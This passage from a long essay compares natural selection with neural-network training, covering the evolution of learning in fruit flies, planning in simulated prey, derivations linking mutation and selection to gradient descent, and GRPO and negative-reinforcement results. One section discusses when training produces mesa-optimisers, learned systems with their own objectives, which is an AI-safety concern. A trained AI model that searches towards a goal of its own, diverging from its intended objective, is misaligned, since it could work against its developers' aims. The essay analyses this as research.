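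AlphaZero's training ought to count as optimisation on any reasonable definition, and Fowler admitted in response that the example had "scuttled" the idea that evolution is a different kind of thing. Fowler still held the narrower view that something is wrong with requiring an optimiser to represent its objective explicitly, and said this had been the main point all along.

Byrnes guessed that the requirement is there to exclude cheating. Without it, one could call a rock an optimiser by inventing the objective of being exactly that rock. Byrnes thought it would be enough if one could work out the objective fairly directly from how the process operates, without running the whole process. Selection meets this looser condition over short periods, because anyone who knows how the lizards compete can say which type will spread next. It also meets the condition over long periods for the nesting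 birds, where the score is the number of young per nest. For the lizards over many years, there is no score to find, even by running the process.

*Evolution is an observation, not a process* challenges anyone who thinks that evolution optimises to name its most successful product. There are about 8 billion humans but over 30 billion chickens, and ants outnumber both, though they belong to thousands of species. One reader replied that evolution optimises an objective that changes slowly over time, and another that selection, at least, is as active a force as gravity. The author made a similar retreat, writing "Yeah I think I'm wrong about this". The challenge makes the wrong comparison in any case, because selection within a population acts on differences between its members. The number of chickens in the world has no bearing on whether longer-legged wolves leave more young than other wolves.

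### Local optimisation

Claim 4 is correct if it means that selection maximises no single quantity everywhere. The prisoner's dilemma shows that selection does not always maximise average fitness, and the lizard example rules out any other fixed score. But the claim is wrong if it means that selection is not an optimisation process at all. While conditions stay much the same and offspring resemble their parents closely enough, selection reliably moves a population towards higher fitness in those conditions, which is optimisation in the broad sense.

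How long such a stretch lasts depends on the trait. It is a few years for the lizards' throat colours but may be many millions for sharper eyesight, because seeing better at the same cost helps an animal in many different surroundings, whatever its rivals are like. The complex organs that make people compare selection to an engineer need a long run of improvements in the same direction, so they are most likely to come from traits for which selection had something steady to maximise.

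## When selection produces organisms that learn and plan

Claim 5 of the elimination argument, that selection gives no reason to expect organisms that are themselves optimisers, would not follow from the first four claims even if all four were true. A hawk that hunts mice only removes them and does not aim to improve them. But if mice that think a few steps ahead escape more often, and their young inherit the ability, the hunting will eventually leave a population of mice that plan. Selection can therefore produce animals that have objectives, even if it has none itself.

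Conversely, a process that optimises perfectly need not produce optimisers. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has so few positions that a player with a table of the best reply to each can never lose. Hubinger and colleagues use the game as an example of a task that simple rules solve completely, so training need not produce a program that searches. Someone who examined every possible program and picked the best player might well pick the table. So whether selection produces optimisers depends on whether organisms that search leave more offspring than those that don't, given the resources that searching uses, rather than on whether selection itself optimises.

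### From reflexes to plans

The simplest way to deal with danger is a fixed response, made without weighing alternatives. Fish, for example, have a specialised nerve cell called the Mauthner cell that shortens the time they take to start an escape (Mugan and MacIver, 2020, *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*).

A plastic response varies with conditions. Some water fleas grow a protective helmet if the water carries chemical traces of predators, and many birds start courting when the days lengthen, without having to learn that spring is a good time to breed. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, explains that selection shapes the rule behind such a response over many generations, and that the rule works only for one kind of signal and one kind of response.

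Learning can help animals deal with situations that none of their ancestors met. Birds soon learn to press a lever or peck at a geometric shape for food, whereas selection would take many generations to produce the same behaviour. In *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013) gave fruit flies good food that smelled of apple and unpalatable food that smelled of orange. They then tested the flies in a large greenhouse with traps that smelled of the two fruits. These flies were more likely to choose apple than flies with the opposite experience. The flies inherited a dislike of bad food and an ability to connect it with an odour, but they had to learn which odour to avoid.

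A learner usually has to make a mistake before it can avoid repeating it, and it cannot learn from a mistake that kills it. An animal that plans compares the likely results of several actions before it takes any of them, so it can avoid some mistakes without making them first. The strict definition of an optimiser requires this kind of internal search.

### Executing adaptations

An animal can do all of this without aiming to have descendants. In the early 1990s John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. A fitness maximiser would work out how to leave the most descendants in its present circumstances. An adaptation executer has mechanisms that spread because they raised its ancestors' fitness, and it keeps using them whether or not they still raise fitness. For example, a rat will learn to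 press a lever for water sweetened with saccharin, which provides no energy. The rat uses its ability to learn to satisfy a taste for sweetness, and a similar taste now makes people overweight.

This distinction does not support claim 5, because an adaptation may itself be a search. A rat that plans a route to sweet water is executing an adaptation for planning. An animal can search for things other than ways to increase its fitness. Humans are the extreme case, since they can plan to have no children.

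An animal could hardly learn from fitness directly, because learning requires a signal that arrives while the animal can still change its behaviour. A fly tastes a bitter fruit at once, but it dies long before its last grandchild hatches. Taste, pain and hunger provide signals that arrive in time.

### When learning pays

Learning takes time and energy, and learners make mistakes. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently, and some young birds die because they are not yet good at finding food. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, therefore treats the evolution of learning as a balance between its benefits and drawbacks. The main benefit is speed, since a learner can change its behaviour within its lifetime, while inherited behaviour changes only from one generation to the next.

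According to Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, theorists agree that whether learning evolves depends largely on how predictable and how fast environmental change is. An inborn preference for the best food works as well as learning if that food never changes, and it avoids the mistakes an animal makes while learning. If the best food changes from hour to hour, what an animal learned in the morning is no use in the afternoon. Learning is favoured between these extremes, when conditions change too fast for selection to keep up but last long enough for an animal to use what it has learned.

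Suppose that orange is the better fruit in 90 per cent of the places where flies live, and that a fly that samples both fruits then chooses correctly 85 per cent of the time. A fly with an inborn preference for orange does better, even if sampling does not reduce the number of offspring a fly has. If orange is better in only 60 per cent of places, the fly that samples does better as long as sampling reduces its offspring by less than about 29 per cent.

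In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) complained that biologists had "few hard facts about how learning evolves". *Experimental evolution of cognition*, from Dunlap's laboratory, describes their approach of breeding flies under different patterns of change and reliability to see how learning and inborn preferences evolve. In the doctoral thesis *Change and reliability* (2009), Dunlap concluded that both factors matter. In a later experiment, Dunlap and Stephens paired a nasty taste with either a colour or an odour for dozens of generations. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of inborn tendencies in learning, reports that the flies' ability to learn came to depend on how reliable each pairing had been for their ancestors. A similar history may explain why rats connect a taste with sickness, and a light or sound with an electric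 shock, more easily than the reverse.

### Breeding better learners

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept flies for 51 generations in conditions that favoured learning. In each generation, the females could lay eggs on food made with orange juice or pineapple juice, one of which contained quinine, which tastes bitter but has no smell. Three hours later the researchers offered fresh dishes of both foods without quinine and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. The fruit paired with quinine alternated between generations.

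No inborn preference could keep up with this. A lineage that laid all its eggs on orange would die out in the first pineapple generation. One that always laid half its eggs on each fruit would hedge its bets, like the plant whose seeds produce two forms, but would lose half its eggs every generation. Having some flies prefer orange and others pineapple would not help much either, because each round of selection would make one kind more common just as the other fruit became the right choice. A fly that learns can lay most of her eggs on the right fruit in every generation.

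To score learning, Mery and Kawecki took the share of eggs laid on orange by flies that had found pineapple bitter, and subtracted the share laid on orange by flies that had found orange bitter. Averaged over one generation with bitter orange and one with bitter pineapple, flies with a score of L lay (1 + L)/2 of their eggs on the right fruit, whatever their inborn preference. A score of only 0.2 therefore puts 60 per cent of the eggs on the right fruit, a fifth more than the 50 per cent for flies that do not learn.

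At the start, the flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations learned well. Kawecki reports that ordinary flies could reach similar scores with enough training, but the selected flies learned faster and remembered longer. The selected flies also became better at avoiding an odour that had been paired with violent shaking, so selection had improved a fairly general ability.

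The flies were still executing adaptations. The researchers raised all the larvae on cornmeal, so the quinine never harmed any fly's offspring. The females avoided it because they had inherited a dislike of bitter tastes, and they did not know the rule the researchers used to choose the eggs.

As the flies evolved to learn better, their larvae became worse at competing for food and the adults lived shorter lives. Mery and Kawecki made larvae from each population compete with larvae of a white-eyed strain for too little food for all to survive. Larvae from unselected populations made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their trials, while larvae from selected populations made up only about 55 per cent in theirs. Crosses between populations ruled out inbreeding as the cause. Lifespan was also 15 per cent shorter in selected females than in unselected ones, and 10 per cent shorter in males.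 Conversely, flies that evolved to age slowly or to grow on poor food became worse learners.

These drawbacks may explain why wild flies do not learn as well as they could. In such crowded conditions, laying a fifth more eggs on the right fruit would not make up for having almost a third fewer survivors.

### How learning guides selection

Mery also found that learning can evolve when the best choice stays the same in every generation, which the simple theory does not predict. An inborn preference takes time to evolve, and learning may help in the meantime.

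In 1896 James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning can also guide evolution, even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Lloyd Morgan, who had earlier distinguished elimination from selection, made a similar proposal that year. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case of this "Baldwin effect". Each of their organisms has a network with 20 possible connections. One gene controls each connection and specifies whether it is present, absent or left to learning.

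Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible networks is useful, and a nearly correct network is no better than a completely wrong one. Without learning, selection cannot favour any network over another until an organism happens to have all 20 connections right, and mating will then probably break up the combination. The simulated populations that could not learn never solved the problem.

Organisms that can learn try random settings for their undecided connections and stop if they find the good network. If all the fixed genes are right and ten connections are undecided, each attempt has a one in 1,024 chance of success. An organism that makes 1,000 attempts in its life then has a 62 per cent chance of finding the good network. With five undecided connections, it would need only 32 attempts on average. Organisms with more correct genes therefore tend to do better, and selection can improve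 the population step by step. In the simulation, a population of learners found the good network after producing far fewer than a million organisms.

Selection did not replace learning entirely. An organism with three undecided connections needs only eight attempts on average, so fixing the last few genes brings little advantage.

*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* objects that Hinton and Nowlan simulated random search rather than learning as such. A more important limitation for claim 5 is that the organisms must recognise the good network when they find it. Hinton and Nowlan say that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. Their simulation therefore assumes that the organism contains some measure of success, and does not explain how selection could produce one. They also accept that the effect matters little if the fitness landscape already has gentle slopes,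 which selection could climb without help.

Mery and Kawecki later tested the effect by selecting flies for choosing the same fruit in every generation and letting only some of them learn from quinine. Learning sped up the evolution of an inborn preference for pineapple, which the flies had at first chosen 40 per cent of the time, but slowed it for orange, which they had at first chosen 57 per cent of the time.

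Kawecki tentatively suggests that learning speeds up selection if it helps the genetically better individuals most, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. A fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit hardly ever tries the right one, so it learns less than an undecided fly. But when most flies already prefer the right fruit, learning mainly helps the others catch up, which reduces the differences that selection acts on.

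### Starting out ready to learn

If animals learn during their lives, selection can act on the state they start in. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* gives a simple model in which any failure may kill a young animal, so its chance of growing up is the product of its chances of surviving each attempt at a task. Suppose it must make ten dangerous attempts, and survives each with a probability of 0.9 before it has learned the skill and 0.99 afterwards. If it learns after two attempts, it has a 75 per cent chance of growing up. If it learns after eight, the chance is 42 per cent, although it ends up just as skilled.

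In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) selected artificial neural networks for how well they did after learning facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. In every generation, the researchers trained the networks briefly by gradient descent and chose parents from the three that then did best. The offspring received their parents' weights from before the training, with small random changes, so they inherited nothing their parents had learned.

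After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task than at the start. With further training, however, they reached the required standard in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. Selection had apparently made them ready to learn the task without making them good at it. But evolving them took 40 million passes (4,000 generations of 100 networks, with 100 passes each).

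The editors of the journal *eLife* called the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that are repeatedly trained and randomly changed without selection, to see how much selection contributed. Another pointed out that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms already inherited a starting state from which they learned. The networks also evolved on the same task that Midler and Vazquez tested them on, so we cannot tell whether they had become better at learning other things, as the flies had.

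### When planning pays

Mugan and MacIver modelled prey that must cross a grid of 15 by 15 squares to reach safety while being chased by a predator that is on average one and a half times as fast. Some of the prey plan by simulating sequences of their own moves and the predator's, and they plan again after every move. The best planners could look about six moves ahead. An animal that can move in four directions has 4⁶, or 4,096, possible sequences of six moves. The shortest route to safety takes 14 moves, and there are about 268 million possible sequences of that length.

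Other prey rely on habit. They choose a complete route that has led to safety before and follow it to the end, whatever the predator does.

On an open grid imitating open water, planning became more useful the further the prey could see. But habit worked just as well as the deepest planning, because the successful routes were all similar and kept to the edges. The researchers then added obstacles to imitate land. Habit again matched planning when there were very few obstacles or very many. With a moderate number, which left a patchwork of open and closed areas, the planners survived more often. They hid behind obstacles and lured the predator away, and no single route worked often enough to make a good habit. When the researchers limited how far prey could see in these surroundings, planners did no better than prey that relied on habit.

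Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning became worthwhile after vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago, because animals can see about 100 times as far in air as in water. Their simulation cannot show that planning would evolve, since nothing in it reproduces. The simulated prey also have a perfect map and an accurate idea of how the predator behaves, and thinking puts them at no disadvantage.

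Habit is also a weak comparison here, because a real mouse that never plans can still run from a hawk it sees. Adding a simple rule like that might have narrowed the gap between habit and planning. But the weakness of habit cannot explain why planners that imagined more possibilities did better than planners that imagined fewer, especially among a moderate number of obstacles.

An animal does not have to plan all the time to benefit from planning. Mugan and MacIver also tested prey that planned only when entering or crossing areas with many ways in and out, and followed habits elsewhere. These prey survived about as often as those that planned constantly.

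### The conditions for mesa-optimisation

These findings largely agree with the conditions under which Hubinger and colleagues expect training to produce a mesa-optimiser. The first is a varied task. Training can prepare a response for each situation in advance, or it can build a system that searches for a response when the situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues express the total optimisation applied to each situation as

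(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Optimisation is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of remaining options. P is the number of bits of optimisation that training can do, and N is the number of different situations. The trained system itself does x bits of optimisation in each situation, and f(x) is the number of bits training must use to make this possible.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and training needs 20 bits to build each bit of search. If there are 10 situations, responses prepared in advance get 100 bits each, while using all 1,000 bits to build search gives each situation only 50. If there are 100 situations, prepared responses get 10 bits each, and search still gives 50. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it assumes that every situation needs a completely different solution. Prey among scattered obstacles resemble the case with many situations, and prey on the open grid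 resemble the case with few.

Search can also save space. A list of every turn in one long maze may take up more room than a general method for solving mazes, so a process that favours compact solutions may produce the general method even if it uses only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues think this applies to evolution, because genes specify a brain only indirectly and cannot list all its details. Training sets the weights of a network directly, so it lacks this pressure, although it tends to favour simple solutions for other reasons. Limited capacity can also make search less likely, because a system must be large enough to contain a search algorithm.

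A system that searches also needs time and memory while it runs. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to favour prepared responses. Fish often have only about a second to react to a predator, which leaves little time for planning. Animals also need energy to think. According to Kawecki, the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest.

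Even where search would be useful, a process that works by small steps can reach it only if the intermediate steps also help, or at least do little harm. Mery and Kawecki's flies met this condition, since every small improvement in learning put more eggs on the right fruit. Planning may not meet it, because half a planning algorithm may be useless. Mugan and MacIver's simulation provides no evidence either way, because the researchers built the planners themselves.

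Claim 5 is therefore right that selection alone gives no reason to expect optimisers, and many organisms do well without planning. But knowing the conditions as well can give us a reason. If animals often meet new situations, can foresee the results of their actions and can spare the effort, selection will favour any heritable improvement in planning that appears.

### Whether brains are optimisers

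People clearly meet the strict definition at least sometimes. Someone who compares several routes to the airport and takes the fastest is searching through options for the one that scores best.

Some of the best evidence from other animals comes from rats. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, fire when the rat is in a particular place, so researchers can work out its position from these cells' activity. Mugan and MacIver describe an experiment by Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) in which a rat paused at a fork in a maze. Within half a second, the position the cells indicated moved ahead of the rat.

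Some researchers interpret this as the rat imagining where it might go. If so, the rat is producing options, but the definition also requires it to score them against an objective. Current theories suggest that the hippocampus works with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to sort through the options. The objective is less clear. A rat may want food at one moment and safety at the next, and this experiment does not identify a part of its brain that represents its objective.

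The fly that learns to avoid orange is a borderline case. As far as the experiments show, it doesn't compare imagined choices before it acts. But Hubinger and colleagues also count learning algorithms as optimisers, and the fly's brain may search through possible settings in a similar way, with taste as the score. Hubinger and colleagues admit there is no general and precise definition of an optimiser, so there may be no definite answer.

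Animals that can plan often act from habit instead. When a problem stays the same, rats shift from planning to habit, and a different brain circuit controls their behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, but they say the assumption needs more study. Brains give some reason to doubt it, since the same animal may plan towards one goal, then another, and then act from habit.

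## How gradient descent resembles selection and how it differs

Claim 6 of the elimination argument is that training a neural network resembles natural selection. Claims 1 to 3 are about how selection works, namely that it removes the poorly fitted, improves no organism and relies on variety. Two processes can work very differently and still move in the same direction on average, so it matters in which respects training and selection are alike.

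### Mutation and selection as a gradient step

A short derivation shows that a simplified form of natural selection is, on average, gradient descent. The derivation represents a genome as a list of numbers, x, with fitness f(x). In each generation, one parent leaves two offspring, an exact copy of itself and a mutant with the genome x + m, where m is a small random change. One of the two becomes the next parent, and the fitter one has the better chance.

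If the mutation is very small, the mutant's advantage is m · ∇f(x), which is the size of the mutation times the slope of fitness in that direction. Its chance of winning is then about ½ + c(m · ∇f(x)), where c measures how strict selection is. The genome moves by m if the mutant wins and otherwise stays where it is. When we average over all possible mutations, the halves cancel because each mutation is as likely as its opposite. What remains is

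average step = c s² ∇f(x),

where s² is the variance of the mutations in each direction. This is a step of gradient descent on the loss −f(x), with a step size (or learning rate) of c s².

Suppose that fitness rises with a slope of 2 in one trait and 1 in another, and that each mutation moves one of the two traits up or down by 0.1. If the chance of winning follows the standard logistic curve, a mutant with more of the first trait wins 55 per cent of the time and one with less wins 45 per cent. For the second trait, the figures are 52.5 and 47.5 per cent. On average, the first trait rises by 0.0025 per generation and the second by 0.00125, the same 2:1 ratio as the slopes.

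In any one generation, however, the genome either stays the same or jumps by 0.1, 36 times the average step. If the slopes stay constant, the steady trend takes about 640 generations to move the genome as far as the random jumps typically do. The derivation therefore matches the average step of the two processes but not their noise, which comes from the choice of training examples in stochastic gradient descent and from mutations and chance survival in this model of selection.

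### Relaxing the assumptions

The derivation assumes that f never changes. If a type's fitness depends on how common its rivals are, each generation still takes a step up the current slope, but the slope shifts as the population changes. The side-blotched lizards keep climbing in this way and repeatedly return to where they started. The closest parallel in AI is a program such as AlphaZero that trains against itself, rather than one trained on a fixed set of examples.

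It also assumes that a genome is a list of fixed length whose entries can change by any amount. But DNA has four letters, and genomes gain and lose stretches of it. Strictly speaking, fitness therefore has no slope, only differences between neighbouring genomes. *Direct From Darwin* answers that the theory of inherited traits has always treated them as continuous, and that Darwin's reasoning doesn't require genes made of separate letters.

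Mutations must also be equally likely in all directions. If they tend to reduce a trait, the average step includes half of that reduction, because a mutant wins about half the time. The trait then declines even where it makes no difference to fitness. Unequal mutation sizes do less harm, because the population still goes uphill, though by a less direct route. If mutations in the first trait above were half as large, its average movement would fall to a quarter, and the second trait would change twice as fast as the first despite its gentler slope.

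When mutations are large, selection no longer follows the local fitness slope, because the slope at one point is a poor guide to fitness far away. Large mutations can also carry a lineage across a dip in fitness that small steps would not cross. In nature, mutation and selection together determine both the step size and the noise, while an engineer can choose the step size separately.

Finally, the derivation allows only one parent at a time and no sexual reproduction. A larger population behaves the same way if mutations are so rare that each one either spreads to every member or disappears before the next arises. When several spread at once, they compete, and a good mutation may lose to a better one. Sexual reproduction can restore the result, because it combines mutations that arose in different animals. But the result then requires that genes mix throughout the population, which rules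 out its splitting into separate species, and that each mutation has the same effect whichever others are present.

### Variation as a learning rate

Grimmer's proof in *Direct From Darwin* starts from a whole population instead of one parent. It assumes that organisms reproduce without sex, that their genomes are continuous and that fitness does not depend on how common a type is. Grimmer follows a group of relatives whose genomes form a narrow bell-shaped distribution, and shows that its average genome changes in each generation by approximately

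V × (slope of log fitness),

where V is the variance within the group. This is gradient ascent with the variance as the learning rate. It restates in another form what the Price equation showed about the wolves, that selection works faster when there is more variation.

A group that descends from a single organism starts with no variance, so its average does not move at first. Mutation then adds an amount μ² to the variance in each generation, and the steps grow in proportion to μ², 2μ², 3μ² and so on. Before long the group is too varied for the formula to hold. Grimmer therefore follows only a randomly chosen, narrower part of it. The random choice shifts the average a little, which is genetic drift seen from inside one lineage. The variance of this shift must be

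W = μ² − (V′ − V),

where V′ is the variance in the next generation. If the learning rate falls from 0.010 to 0.009 and μ² is 0.0001, for example, W is 0.0011, or eleven times what a constant learning rate would require. The learning rate also cannot rise by more than μ² per generation, since only mutation adds variance.

The paper proves that gradient ascent with this amount of noise faithfully simulates one lineage of an evolving population, as long as the population stays narrow enough. Simulating many lineages and weighting them by their success reproduces the whole population. The same holds for several more elaborate training methods that take longer steps in some directions than in others. It also holds for Adam after a small change to its momentum, the part of each step that continues in the direction of recent ones.

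Engineers do not add the required noise when they train models, so this does not prove that ordinary training is natural selection. The noise can make a large difference. Grimmer tried the method with equal variance in all directions on a standard test, a narrow curving ridge that leads up to a peak. The learning rate had to be about 0.000003 to satisfy the proof's assumptions, while the mutation variance was 0.0001, and the simulated lineage wandered almost at random.

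Still, the resemblance is close enough to be useful. *Direct From Darwin* reports that Whitelam and colleagues showed in 2021 that randomly mutating a network's weights approximates gradient descent with added noise, which explains why the two methods perform comparably in tests. It also describes work by Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) connecting two findings that researchers had made separately. Populations with high mutation rates tend to favour genomes that mutations damage little over fitter but more fragile ones. Similarly, AI researchers study "flat minima", where small changes to a network's weights hardly affect its loss.

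### One network and a calculated direction

In ordinary training, designers write down a loss and usually keep it fixed. Evolution has such a fixed score only under the special conditions that Metz and colleagues identified. Training can still fail to reduce the loss. With the loss (w − 3)² and a step size of 1.1, a weight that starts at 0 jumps to 6.6, which is further from 3 than it started. But training can't cycle the way the lizards do, with each set of weights beating the last one and losing to the next, because the same loss ranks every set of weights.

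Gradient descent also calculates the slope for all the weights together and changes them in the downhill direction, so it doesn't have to try random changes and wait for the good ones to spread. Half of all random changes go downhill too, but with a million weights, a random change typically has only about a thousandth of its length along the slope. With a billion weights, the fraction is about one part in 32,000.

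Gradient descent also assigns credit more precisely than selection does. When a fast wolf survives, all its genes survive with it, including the harmful ones, and it takes many generations of mixing to separate those from the useful ones. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each weight. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its slope is zero and the weight doesn't change, unless the designers have added a penalty on large weights. Morgan expected useless features of animals to persist for a similar reason.

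Gradient descent involves no reproduction or death, which can be a disadvantage. Grimmer imagines a maze in which fitness is the same everywhere along the corridors, zero inside the walls and higher beyond the exit. A population spreads along the corridors through mutation until some members get out. Gradient descent would not move a single network from the same starting point, because the slope there is zero.

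Some training methods are closer to selection than gradient descent is. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes one that makes random changes to the weights of a trained model, tests the resulting models, and combines the predictions of those that do well. Unlike gradient descent, this method has a population and discards the models that do badly.

Claims 1 to 3 are therefore hard even to state about gradient descent. Claim 1 requires a population from which to remove the poorly fitted, but a training step is more like repair than removal, because the new weights are the old ones with a calculated correction. Claim 2 becomes false if we put the network in the organism's place, because training exists to improve that particular network. We could instead follow Grimmer and treat the network as the average of a lineage, but the organisms in that lineage are imaginary, and the variety that claim 3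 requires becomes a single number that an engineer chooses.

The proofs therefore support the elimination argument less than claim 6 suggests. They show that selection and training move in similar directions on average, which is the sense in which selection does optimise. But the argument depends on both processes removing failures without improving individuals, and they differ in this respect.

### Single examples and whole lifetimes

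Even if both processes are forms of hill climbing, evolution may favour general-purpose search more strongly than gradient descent does. The argument is that a mutation has a whole lifetime in which to prove useful. By one estimate, a person uses each neuron in the cortex about 240 million times in the 50 or so years in which they might have children. Gradient descent instead works out which changes would help with each training example and averages them over a batch, and a neuron in a language model fires only once for each word the model predicts. Training would then favour many narrow improvements, while evolution would favour machinery that is useful again and again, such as the ability to plan.

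The averaging matters more than this argument implies. The average of the slopes for single examples equals the slope of the average loss, so calculating them one at a time makes no difference. Suppose that in a batch of 100 examples, raising one weight reduces the loss on every example at a rate of 0.1, while raising another reduces it on a single example at a rate of 1 and does not affect the rest. The average rates are 0.1 and 0.01, so training raises the first weight ten times as fast. Momentum extends the averaging over many batches. Engineers can also filter out changes that would reduce the loss on some examples but not on others.

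Another reply is that gradient descent might build machinery whose parts are useless separately, because it changes all the weights at once, whereas natural selection usually has to favour each part as it appears. However, each change in gradient descent must also be helpful, and on a much finer scale than in evolution. Both points are partly right. Suppose that a network's output is a × b, that the output should be 1, and that the loss is (ab − 1)². If both weights are exactly 0, changing either one alone doesn't affect the output, so both slopes are zero and the weights never change. If both begin at 0.01, each makes the other slightly useful. With a step size of 0.1, they initially grow by about 20 per cent per step, and the output passes one half after 25 steps. Engineers start networks with small random weights, so the parts of a useful mechanism may be present in weak form from the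 beginning. Whether this is enough for something as complicated as planning is unknown.

The strongest part of the argument concerns delayed results. An animal's choice today may affect whether it breeds next year, while a language model in its first stage of training gets a separate score for each word. In reinforcement learning, however, a reasoning model may write 30,000 words before it receives a single reward, using much the same machinery at each word, and the reward depends on how all the steps fit together. This is still 8,000 times fewer uses of that machinery than in the estimate for a human lifetime, but by the argument's own measure it brings training closer to evolution. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, says that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power on balance than the first stage, and covers about a million environments.

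### Reinforcement learning as selection among answers

Reinforcement learning is the part of training that most resembles selection, because the model produces varied answers and the successful ones become more common. One widely used method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and gives each answer a weight of

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and two of eight answers are right, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven are right, each right answer's weight is only +0.38 and the wrong answer's is −2.65. If all eight are right, or all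 eight wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

As in soft selection, an answer's success depends on how it compares with its rivals. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies how such training can make a model's strategies collapse into a few. In its analysis, a response's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times what the paper calls its "evolution advantage". Similarly, the share of long-legged wolves changes in proportion to their current share times their advantage over the average wolf. Both rules favour types that are already common enough to be tried often.

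The resemblance is limited because the same weights produce every response. The paper's formula therefore includes a term for each pair of responses, even to different questions. A success on one question can make similar answers to other questions more likely, whereas a wolf's survival does not make wolves in another forest run faster.

We can state claims 1 to 3 here by treating the answers as the organisms. Claim 2 holds, since training does not rewrite an answer the model has already given. The part of claim 3 about selection needing variety also holds, because the model learns nothing from a group of equally good answers. Claim 1 becomes testable, because researchers can train a model only to avoid its failures.

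### Penalising failure and rewarding success

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, ran this test on two language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained the models on 7,500 mathematics problems, and the models attempted each problem in a batch eight times. One version only made right answers more likely, and another only made wrong answers less likely. For comparison, they also trained the models with GRPO and an older method, PPO, which use both right and wrong answers.

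The researchers then measured the percentage of problems a model solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in up to 256 attempts. The second figure is high only if the model can produce varied approaches. The table gives both percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a general test (MATH) and two sets of competition problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 |
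|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Rewarding right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalising wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of full weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

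Penalising wrong answers alone produced most of the improvement in single attempts, and it did not leave the model worse than the original at any number of attempts. Rewarding right answers made single attempts about as accurate, but the model's answers became less varied, and with 16 attempts it solved fewer problems than the original on all three tests. The differences on AIME 2025 are less impressive than they look, because the test has only 30 problems and a rise from 46.7 to 53.3 per cent means two more solved.

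The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long "thinking" stage. The researchers trained and tested it without one. Penalising wrong answers raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent it achieves with thinking. Rewarding right answers did not improve its accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by calculating how a single update changes the model's probabilities for the next word. Suppose the model gives a wrong word a probability of 50 per cent and two acceptable words 40 and 10 per cent. If it picks the wrong word, a penalty lowers that word's underlying score in proportion to 0.5 × 0.5 and raises the other two in proportion to 0.5 × 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.1. For an update of size 1, the wrong word falls to about 40 per cent and the acceptable words rise to about 50 and 11 per cent. If the model instead picks the more likely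 acceptable word and gets a reward, the wrong word again falls to about 40 per cent and the chosen word rises to about 50 per cent, but the other acceptable word falls to about 9.5 per cent and may almost disappear over many updates.

As in the comparison between culling the worst cattle and breeding only from the best, the milder method preserves more variation. But penalising a word differs from pure elimination because it also changes the balance between the acceptable words. If we removed some of the wrong word's probability and shared it out proportionally, the two acceptable words would stay in the ratio of 4 to 1. The penalty raises the ratio to about 4.6 to 1, slightly favouring the more common word.

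The experiment supports a weak form of claim 1, that removing failures could produce most of the improvement, but undermines the conclusion people usually draw from it. A process that only discouraged failure made a model much better at mathematics because the model already produced right answers fairly often. Zhu and colleagues say that the penalties refine what the model knows instead of introducing new behaviour, and they recommend the approach for models that start out strong. Learning stops once the model no longer makes mistakes on the training problems, just as improvement nearly stops under hard selection once every animal meets the standard. The best overall results came from combining the penalties with a small reward for right answers.

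*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from wrong answers that are nearly right than from random wrong ones. It proposes training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning for other models to learn from. Breeders have no equivalent, because a dead animal contributes nothing to the herd, however close it came to surviving.

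### Which traits spread

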